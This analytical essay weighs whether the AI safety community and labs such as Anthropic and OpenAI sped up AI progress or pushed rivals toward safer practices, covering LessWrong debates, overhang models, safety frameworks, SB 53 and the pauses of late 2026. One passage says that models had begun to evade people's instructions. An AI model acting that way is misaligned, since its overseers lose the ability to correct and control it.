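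### The Lightcone discussion

Habryka made a much broader claim when Lightcone closed its Berkeley office for people working on AI risk and related causes. *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* reproduces internal messages in which he explained why he no longer wanted to help the community grow. In January 2023 he wrote that the community had played a substantial part in founding DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and had probably had a "quite large counterfactual effect on AI timelines". In October 2022 he had observed that learning about the risks of AGI seemed to make people more eager to build it.

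That message also argued that people worried about AGI had done so much of the work towards it that their absence would have made a big difference. Habryka acknowledged another explanation, that the community attracts intelligent people who are open to strange ideas and who might have advanced AI wherever they worked. He thought this less likely.

When Lightcone published the messages on LessWrong in March 2023, readers asked how large the effect was. The former AI hobbyist, who by then worked on safety, had the impression from a conversation that Habryka meant more than a decade. The hobbyist thought that even if the community had given AGI research a ten-year head start, a world without it would have reached AGI less than four years later.

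The hobbyist's main reason was that demand for video games would have improved graphics chips anyway. As experiments became cheaper, more people would have tried making neural networks larger, until one of them persuaded an investor to fund something big. The hobbyist had experimented with unusual AI projects for fun and thought they would have noticed the opportunity themselves. A much longer delay would be likely only if progress had depended on a long series of ideas, each required for the next.

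Habryka replied that ten years was a "quite extreme" average estimate, and put the chance that the community had sped up AGI by more than a decade at 3%. But he did not think AGI was bound to arrive soon regardless, so he thought the effect depended heavily on the details. He gave no central estimate. Another commenter, who was "very angry about what happened", put the average at around five years but did not show how they reached that figure.

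A person who had helped revive LessWrong had thought people meant 10–40 years, and was surprised that the estimates were so low. This person would not have given up everything LessWrong had achieved, including its explanation of the risks, to get back five years. The reply was that someone would have tried today's methods within a decade as computers became cheaper, unless hardware had stopped improving.

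Another commenter listed researchers who would have worked on AI without LessWrong, including Hinton, LeCun, Sutskever and Hassabis. The list is good evidence against delays of several decades, since these people were already producing much of the field's best work. It is weaker evidence against delays of a few years, because large models also required funding. Hassabis's first major investor reached him through the community, and Sutskever did his work on GPT at a lab whose founders started it partly out of fear of AI.

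### Anthropic and the date of ChatGPT

In another LessWrong discussion, in mid-2023, a critic guessed that Anthropic by itself had brought AI timelines forward by 3–5 months in the previous nine months. The critic argued that only OpenAI and Anthropic had released models at the highest level, so without Anthropic, OpenAI would have felt less pressure and would probably have released ChatGPT and GPT-4 later. The critic also said that OpenAI now had to respond to a version of Claude that could read far longer documents.

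Holden Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, replied that releasing a product some months early does not bring advanced AI forward by as many months. If OpenAI had delayed ChatGPT, its researchers would have kept working on larger models. The companies best placed to make progress already had plenty of money, and GPT-4 would have been just as impressive when it came out.

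Karnofsky described two ways investors might behave. They might need a certain amount of time after the first burst of excitement, perhaps to raise funds and build data centres. An earlier ChatGPT would then bring everything after it forward. Or they might respond to how capable the best available AI is, in which case ChatGPT's date would matter little as long as GPT-4's stayed the same. He expected the truth to be somewhere in between. If ChatGPT had been released later, politicians would also have begun to pay attention to AI later, which matters to anyone who hopes regulation will slow it down.

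The critic thought the early releases would bring advanced AI forward by even more time than the products had been, because early success attracts money and talent, and AI can help build better AI. Karnofsky answered that all of this was going to happen before advanced AI arrived anyway. Moving it all forward by three months moves advanced AI forward by three months. For the effect to be larger, the early releases must have caused something that would otherwise have happened much later or not at all. The critic did not identify anything like that, so 3–5 months is better read as an estimate of how much earlier the products came out. Even that depends on whether Anthropic was the reason they came out earlier.

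### Whether founding a lab counts as advancing AI

In a 2026 discussion, one participant argued that safety researchers do a small share of AI capabilities work but a large share of safety work, so their effect on safety should usually matter more. Another replied that OpenAI and Anthropic alone accounted for a huge proportion of the decade's progress, and that safety researchers were closely involved in both. If helping to found the labs counts as capabilities work, the community did a very significant share of it.

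The first participant thought the community had unusual influence because few other people took AGI seriously at the time. Now that many researchers do, this participant expected each new person in the safety field to speed up AI much less. The second participant doubted this, arguing that most researchers talk about AGI today because it has become respectable, and that people who think for themselves about where AI is going still supply the plans others follow.

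Nobody in this discussion gave a figure in months, but we can see how much the definition matters. Suppose that progress took T years, that the community did a share f of the work, and that other people would have replaced a fraction p of what it did. If progress is proportional to the amount of work, then without the community it would have taken

T / (1 − f(1 − p)) years

With ten years of progress and invented values for the rest, the delays are:

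| What counts as the community's work | Nobody replaces it | Others replace 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Its own research (5% of the total) | 6 months | 1 month |
| Its research and the labs it helped to found (30%) | 51 months | 8 months |

Counting the labs makes the delay six to eight times as long. But p should be higher when the community gets credit for a whole lab than when it gets credit only for its own research, because many of the lab's staff would have done similar work elsewhere. Christiano came closest to the top right of the table. He thought safety researchers were few, were not trying to speed up AI, and worked in a field where adding people brings diminishing returns.

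### The overhang argument

Many of the lower estimates assume that a field that starts late will catch up. Christiano argued that without RLHF, people would have underestimated language models for longer and then increased spending on them more suddenly. He would prefer that the first AI powerful enough to transform the world cost $10 billion to train instead of $1 billion, because companies that have already spent a lot have less room to accelerate. He also expected most useful safety research to happen when AI is close to being dangerous, because researchers can then study the real problems. On this view, extra years with weak AI would be worth fairly little.

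The effect of catching up is easiest to see in a small model. Suppose that without the community, serious work on AGI would have started S years later. Each year after that, the late field closes a fraction r of the remaining gap. If advanced AI arrives n years after the late start, it arrives behind schedule by about

delay = S × (1 − r)ⁿ

With n = 10, this gives:

| Gap closed each year (r) | Start 2 years late | Start 5 years late | Start 10 years late |
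|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.2 years | 0.5 years | 1.1 years |
| 10% | 0.7 years | 1.7 years | 3.5 years |
| 5% | 1.2 years | 3.0 years | 6.0 years |
| None | 2 years | 5 years | 10 years |
| Gap grows by 5% | 3.3 years | 8.1 years | 16.3 years |

The hobbyist expected a ten-year head start to shrink to 48 months, which would require the late field to close about 9% of the gap each year. The last row applies if early success attracts investment that the late field would not have had, which is Ngo's objection to the overhang argument.

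Cheaper chips would account for only a small part of the catching up. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation used to train leading models had grown four- to fivefold a year, while the computation a dollar buys had grown by only about a third a year. At that rate, five years of falling prices would provide about as much extra computation as one year of actual growth. Most of the rest of the growth came from companies deciding to spend more. The hobbyist's point about video games may explain why somebody would eventually have tried a large model, but it does not show how quickly companies would have raised their spending afterwards.

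The best reason to expect a high r is that spending can rise very fast once investors are convinced. But data centres, power supplies and chip factories take years to build, and some ideas depend on earlier experiments, so late starters would find it harder to catch up on construction and experience than on spending.

How quickly rivals catch up today is poor evidence for r, because they can learn from the leaders. Without the early labs, the late starters would have had nobody to learn from.

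### Manheim's world without a safety movement

David Manheim wrote the imagined history, discussed earlier, in which Yudkowsky never talks to Hassabis or Altman. Manheim was answering people who blame Yudkowsky for speeding up AI and seem to assume that, without him, the world would have had the same concern about safety and more time. In this scenario, Google Brain, Microsoft and a few Chinese labs develop language models slowly, as a dull but profitable service for cloud customers. Nobody calls the models general or tries to make them as large as possible.

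In the story, hobbyists using stolen data are the first to train much larger models, and the big companies quietly adopt the idea. By the start of 2027, the companies are spending billions of dollars and have models more advanced than any in the real world of 2024. The story ends at roughly the same point as *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario in which AI overtakes human researchers within a few years. The late start therefore delays the early milestones by years but the final one hardly at all, and it leaves the world with less practice at controlling AI.

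In this history, companies build models the size of GPT-4 about three years late. The late field would have to close two thirds of the remaining gap each year to shrink it to four months within two years, much faster than in any row of the table. Manheim arrives at four months partly by having companies increase their training data from trillions to quintillions of words and word fragments within months. A quintillion is more than a thousand times what the public web contains, and Manheim does not explain where the rest would come from.

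The scenario would be easier to believe if advanced AI came one or two years late instead of on time. Companies could still discover the value of large models several years late and then grow faster than they did in reality. Manheim's more general point, that a world without the safety-motivated labs would not necessarily be a careful one with more time, does not depend on the delay disappearing.

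### What has changed since 2023

The investment boom that Ngo describes has been much larger than the $10 billion that Habryka and Christiano discussed. This supports Habryka's assumption that the extra investment would last. It also makes it harder to believe that one product launch caused the boom, because companies would hardly have kept spending for years if later models had disappointed them.

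Reasoning models have made reinforcement learning more important than it was when Christiano and Habryka argued about chatbots. Labs now use it to teach models to solve problems, not only to give answers people like. OpenAI's RLHF teams had spent several years applying it to language models, and that experience may have helped. None of the 2023 estimates included this possible effect. But much of the method came from outside that work. DeepSeek's training method, GRPO, is a simplified version of an algorithm that Schulman and colleagues published in 2017 and first tested on simulated robots and video games.

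Faster progress also weakens the overhang argument. A field that starts late needs time to catch up, so more of the original delay remains if advanced AI arrives soon after the start. Suppose serious work had begun five years late and the field then closed 10% of the remaining gap each year. If advanced AI came 20 years after the late start, the delay would have shrunk to about seven months. If it came after only five years, the delay would be about three years.

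## Did safety-motivated labs change how their rivals behave?

A lab that hardly affects when advanced AI arrives could still affect how carefully other companies build it. Dario Amodei gives this as the reason for founding Anthropic. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes a "race to the top" in which other companies can adopt the safety methods a careful lab publishes, they have to match its good practices or lose talented people to it, and its reports on the risks help the public oversee the industry. Critics think a careful lab mostly speeds up the race to build advanced AI, because rivals have to match its models too.

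The strategy assumes that somebody else would build the technology anyway. In a statement quoted by Lawfare, Anthropic calls its work a "calculated bet" that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused labs at the frontier. The bet looks much worse if the field would have moved substantially more slowly without Anthropic.

If Amodei is right, rivals should adopt costly safety practices soon after a careful lab does, before any government asks them to. If the critics are right, rivals should release models sooner or test them less when the careful lab pulls ahead, and that lab should loosen its own rules to keep up. Both could happen at once. Amodei accepts that being ahead speeds up the field, but says a leading company has more influence on its rivals' safety practices. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026)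 that Anthropic is therefore encouraging both a race to build AI faster and a race to improve safety, and that by Amodei's own account it could encourage the safety race from second place. Nobody has measured how much influence Anthropic would lose by being second.

Amodei's most specific evidence concerns hiring. When people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. He says that after a few candidates do this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. The mechanism is plausible, but he names no company or practice, and he has an obvious interest in people believing the story. Mowshowitz adds that candidates may praise a practice because they want to seem a good fit for Anthropic, which would lead rivals to overestimate how much it matters to recruits.

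### The spread of safety frameworks

Published safety frameworks are the best-known case of apparent copying. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which defined levels of dangerous capability and committed the company to pausing if its safeguards fell behind. OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with documents built on the same idea. But governments were asking for such documents at the same time:

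| Company | Framework published | Nearest government summit on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | Britain, November 2023 |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | Britain, November 2023 |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | Seoul, four days later |
| Meta | February 2025 | Paris, the following week |
| xAI | February 2025 (draft) | Paris, the same month |

At the Seoul summit, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the Paris summit. Meta and xAI published theirs at about the deadline, more than 16 months after Anthropic published its own. They were probably keeping their promise to governments rather than competing with Anthropic for staff.

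OpenAI is more likely to have copied Anthropic directly. In October 2023, five weeks after Anthropic published its policy, OpenAI announced that it was working on its own. The announcement also came a week before the British summit, for which the government had asked leading companies to set out their safety policies.

The AI safety community may also have influenced the governments' requests. British guidance for the summit recommended "responsible capability scaling", a phrase close to the name of Anthropic's policy. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and was then called ARC Evals, had helped to develop the idea and was promoting it to other companies. Without Anthropic, METR might have persuaded OpenAI or DeepMind to adopt such a policy first. So the community as a whole looks harder to replace in this case than Anthropic.

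Other companies copied OpenAI and Anthropic in publishing frameworks, but those two have since become less willing to stop alone, which was the most demanding part of the frameworks. In April 2025 OpenAI added that it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause regardless of what others did.

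### Safeguards and outside testing

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help people make biological weapons. OpenAI applied similar precautions to ChatGPT agent in July. The order fits a race to the top, but OpenAI had said in April that its models were close to this level of risk, so it may have added the safeguards independently.

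METR tested both GPT-4 and Claude before their release in March 2023, so outside testing did not begin with one lab copying the other. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators, outsiders who have nearly the same access to a company as its employees. This newer form of outside testing is a better way to judge Anthropic's influence, but Amodei notes that a White House accord later recommended similar steps for the industry. If other labs now accept such evaluators, it will again be hard to tell whether they are following Anthropic or the government.

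### Who should get credit for interpretability?

Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside a neural network. Chris Olah, one of the best known, worked at Google Brain and OpenAI before co-founding Anthropic. In an online discussion in 2026, a sceptic argued that AI companies would have paid for this research anyway, since customers do not want a black box. Another participant replied with a count of citations to each company's recent interpretability papers. Anthropic and Google DeepMind had more citations than OpenAI, and all three had far more than any other company. The participant admitted that the search was crude, but expected almost any definition of interpretability to give the same order.

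The count is evidence against a purely commercial explanation, because Microsoft and Meta also have customers and could afford the research. It does not show that Anthropic influenced DeepMind, since the two labs may have invested in interpretability for the same reasons.

Sparse autoencoders break a network's activity down into many simpler features, some of which people can recognise, such as a reference to a particular city. A small group of researchers outside the big labs published a version for language models in September 2023, and Anthropic published its own in October. Anthropic applied the method to one of its large commercial models in May 2024. OpenAI published results for GPT-4 about two weeks later, and DeepMind released a large collection of sparse autoencoders in July.

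OpenAI could hardly have done its study in two weeks, so it must have started before Anthropic's May paper, though possibly after the October one. Anthropic was also replaceable as the source of the original idea, since the other group published it first. But several members of that group had come through a training programme for AI safety researchers. As with the J/psi particle, each team could have replaced the other, but we can infer little from this about what would have happened without the community that produced both.

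Some form of interpretability research would certainly have existed without people worried about losing control of AI. In 2013 researchers at Oxford were already showing which parts of a picture had led a network to its answer, and the American military's research agency started a programme on explainable AI a few years later. But the field might have been smaller and concentrated on explaining individual decisions to users. A bank that has to justify refusing a loan, for example, needs to explain that decision but doesn't need to understand everything its model has learned.

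### California's SB 53

SB 53, which California's governor signed in September 2025, requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Anthropic endorsed the bill three weeks before he signed it. OpenAI did not follow with its own endorsement, and in August it had asked the governor to let companies comply through federal or European arrangements instead.

A lab can still raise its rivals' standards by helping to pass a law that binds them. Amodei says Anthropic played a key role in SB 53 when supporting regulation was politically risky, and argued for a stronger bill than the one that passed. However, the bill grew out of a report the governor commissioned after vetoing a stricter bill in 2024. California might well have passed a similar law without Anthropic, though perhaps with more difficulty, since opponents could have said that every leading lab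 opposed it.

### Evidence that the labs speed one another up

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 but did not release it at the time. Its *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) says the company chose to use the model for safety research, and began offering it to customers once the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed. By waiting, Anthropic gave up a chance to launch the first popular chatbot.

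Anthropic's decision to hold back its chatbot did not prevent a race. Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in *The Atlantic* in 2023 that OpenAI's leaders hurried to launch ChatGPT partly because they had heard that Anthropic was developing a chatbot. If so, Anthropic put pressure on OpenAI even while holding its own product back. This is some of the best evidence for the critics because it links a specific decision to a reason, although it rests on people's accounts rather than published documents. The episode also shows why restraint may fail when a rival cannot see it or does not expect it to last.

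Release dates are weaker evidence. OpenAI announced GPT-4 on the day Anthropic launched Claude, 14 March 2023, and the two companies released GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Opus 4.6 on the same day in February 2026. But suppose that each company makes ten notable releases a year, spread at random over 250 working days. The expected number of shared dates is

10 × 10 / 250 = 0.4 a year

or about 1.2 over those three years, so two coincidences are not surprising. Even a deliberate clash may only mean that a company moved its announcement by a few days. To show that a rival's release made AI more dangerous, we would need evidence that the company cut short its testing or started training sooner.

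Critics can also point to how Anthropic itself changed. Shaya Zarkesh joined in October 2024, led a research infrastructure team and resigned in the summer of 2026. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026), Zarkesh recalls that Anthropic was at first unsure whether to work on making AI more capable at all, then aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually came to welcome progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better versions of itself. Zarkesh blames competitive pressure for the loss of the commitment to pause. Amodei defends the change, saying it gives the company necessary flexibility.

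METR has since found that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). METR thought that much of the increase came from AI helping with the research. This fits the critics' view that Anthropic no longer holds back, but it doesn't show whether Google or OpenAI moved faster as a result.

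### The pauses of late 2026

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model from November to January at the earliest. The company would use the time to protect the model better against theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how well it follows people's intentions and values. More than 100 technical staff are moving from building models to safety and security work. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models. Customers can still use the existing ones (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*).

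How much such a pause delays the technology depends on the rivals. Suppose that Anthropic would have reached a milestone L weeks before its nearest rival, and that it pauses for d weeks. Let r be the number of weeks by which the rival slows down in response, with a negative number if it speeds up. Whichever company gets there first sets the date, so

delay = the smaller of d and L + r

CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, expects Anthropic's eventual lead to be less than a month. With a lead of four weeks and a pause of six:

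| Rival's response | Delay to the milestone |
|---|---|
| Slows down by 6 weeks | 6 weeks |
| Carries on as before | 4 weeks |
| Speeds up by 2 weeks | 2 weeks |
| Speeds up by 6 weeks | −2 weeks (it comes sooner) |

In the last row, the rival sees a chance to take the lead and works so much harder that the pause backfires. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

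OpenAI's leaders published their own call for limits later the same day. It came only five hours after Amodei's, according to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *ChatGPT四周年，奥特曼急踩超级智能刹车* (2026), so they had probably written most of it before they saw his. Altman and Brockman disclosed in it that OpenAI had paused the training and evaluation of its strongest models in September to work on safeguards and security, "at a real competitive cost". They complained that they often had to make such decisions without knowing whether other labs kept to the same standards. Unannounced pauses create this problem for every lab, because rivals cannot match a pause they don't know about.

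The earlier order of events does not suggest that OpenAI was simply following Anthropic either. On about 12 September, Amodei first called on the industry to slow down, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Several days earlier, Fortune (2026) reported that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, already favoured voluntary steps to slow development, as well as binding rules for every company. Both labs had seen AI advance unusually fast over the summer, and models had begun to evade people's instructions. Shared alarm at these developments could explain much of what each lab did. *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* (The Information) also describes how Altman took his employees through three proposals for slowing down that the industry had discussed.

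A lab can start a race to the top without being the one best known for safety, and in one case Anthropic followed OpenAI. On 22 November OpenAI published figures for its models' loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Leading labs normally keep these figures secret, and Zarkesh called the release an "olive branch", since OpenAI had no assurance that anyone would respond. Anthropic published its own loss curve on 4 December, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026).

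Anthropic did not accept OpenAI's idea of basing a limit on loss. Jared Kaplan pointed out that each company measures loss on its own private code, so the figures are not comparable. He also warned that companies facing a limit on pretraining would do more reinforcement learning instead, which might be more dangerous. His example was two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, which have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of capability. These objections are reasonable, but each company also has reason to prefer a rule that suits its own position.

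Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, mentions rumours that weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in breaking encryption, so the rise may have had other causes. If investors reward caution, rivals would have a commercial reason to copy it, which strengthens Amodei's argument. But a pause that raises a company's value is poor evidence that the company will accept losses for safety.

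### Judgements of conduct and claims about causes

Much of the argument about Anthropic in late 2026 concerned whether it behaves well, which is separate from how it affects others. A company could make its rivals safer despite breaking its promises, or make the race worse while keeping all of them.

*The MisAnthropic Statement*, which the Center for AI Safety organised for Anthropic's stock market debut in November, is almost entirely about Anthropic's own conduct. It accuses the company of weakening its safety pledges, lobbying for self-serving regulation, and racing to build self-improving AI while warning against it. It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company", but makes no claim about what OpenAI or Google would have done without Anthropic.

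Its signatories include scientists with no obvious stake, such as the Nobel laureate Sheldon Glashow, and people with a stake. Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI and now runs another AI company, and Thomas Wolf co-founded Hugging Face, which hosts open models. Several others lead campaigns to halt AI development. People who want AI to go faster and people who want it to stop could both sign the text because it proposes no alternative.

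Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, also signed. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (2026), he considers the defence that AI companies cannot stop the race but can run it more safely than their competitors. He is not sure whether that makes it right to build superintelligence. But he argues that anyone who takes on the task has an even greater duty to try to change the circumstances that seem to require it, and that Anthropic's leaders have not done everything they could. This moral argument would hold even if Anthropic had improved its rivals' behaviour. Soares has long argued that companies should not build superintelligence with current methods.

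Amodei made his fullest defence in October, in a reply to the policy campaigner Nathan Calvin, which Mowshowitz reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026). Calvin had listed nine reasons to doubt the company, among them $500 billion in deals for computing power, the lost commitment to pause, and a draft federal bill that would have overridden many state laws. Amodei answered with safety choices that he said had cost Anthropic a lot:

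- supporting SB 53 and export controls on chips
- blocking requests that might help someone make a biological weapon
- delaying its Mythos model
- refusing to sell to Chinese-owned companies
- clashing with the Pentagon over how it could use Claude.

He agreed that Anthropic had handled some matters badly, including the draft bill. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026) that the company's head of federal affairs had defended the bill as a partial translation of Anthropic's existing proposals. Amodei says in his November essay that states should mostly remain free to pass stricter laws.

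Amodei's list is good evidence that Anthropic sometimes gives up money for safety. It is much weaker evidence of a race to the top, because for most items he does not show that a rival did the same. Mowshowitz says OpenAI has stopped supporting export controls. Mythos is also a doubtful case, because OpenAI released a comparable model, GPT-5.5, in the same month as the Mythos preview.

Zarkesh makes the most direct causal claims, writing that Anthropic accelerated the race by advancing the frontier, by giving Chinese labs models to learn from, and by pressuring OpenAI and Google to concentrate on recursive self-improvement. Zarkesh also argues that Anthropic's distrust of its competitors has made cooperation harder, because the company can justify racing only if the others are worse. Zarkesh saw Anthropic's decisions from inside and has talked to many employees of other labs, but the letter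 cites no document or decision that readers could use to check the effect on OpenAI or Google. Zarkesh also credits Anthropic with useful precedents, published research and real sacrifices.

Some critics accept part of Amodei's claim. CA23 thinks Anthropic's strategy is deeply flawed, but lists as one argument for it that the company has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices. This deserves more weight than the same statement from Amodei because it goes against CA23's main conclusion.

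### Observations that could separate the two claims

Practices that no government requires and few customers would notice are the most informative to watch. For example, Anthropic says it will try waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it to help build the next one. If OpenAI and Google adopt similar waiting periods before any law requires them, that would be good evidence for a race to the top. If they wait for a law, Anthropic's influence would depend on whether it helped pass that law.

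Rivals' behaviour before January 2027 will also be informative if outsiders can see it. If a rival delayed a comparable training run and gave Anthropic's pause as a reason, that would support Amodei. If one brought a run forward or shortened its safety tests to overtake Anthropic, that would support the critics. If both rivals carry on as before, Anthropic's pause will have reduced its lead without changing anyone else's behaviour. Release dates alone cannot distinguish these cases, because most models released in early 2027 will have been in preparation before the announcement.

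Comparing companies could also help. Amodei's hiring mechanism should affect labs that compete with Anthropic for researchers, such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the most, and hardly affect Chinese labs that recruit from a different pool. If both groups adopt a practice at the same time, pressure from governments or the technology itself is a more likely cause than hiring. The comparison would be imperfect because companies that compete for the same people also share customers and regulators.

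Internal messages would be even better evidence. Lawsuits have already made public the emails in which Altman and Musk planned OpenAI, and similar records could show why a company added a safeguard or shortened a test. An email from a Google manager saying that candidates kept asking about Anthropic's safety policy would be nearly conclusive evidence for the race to the top. An order to skip a week of testing because Claude was about to come out would support the critics just as strongly, and a large company's files could easily contain both.
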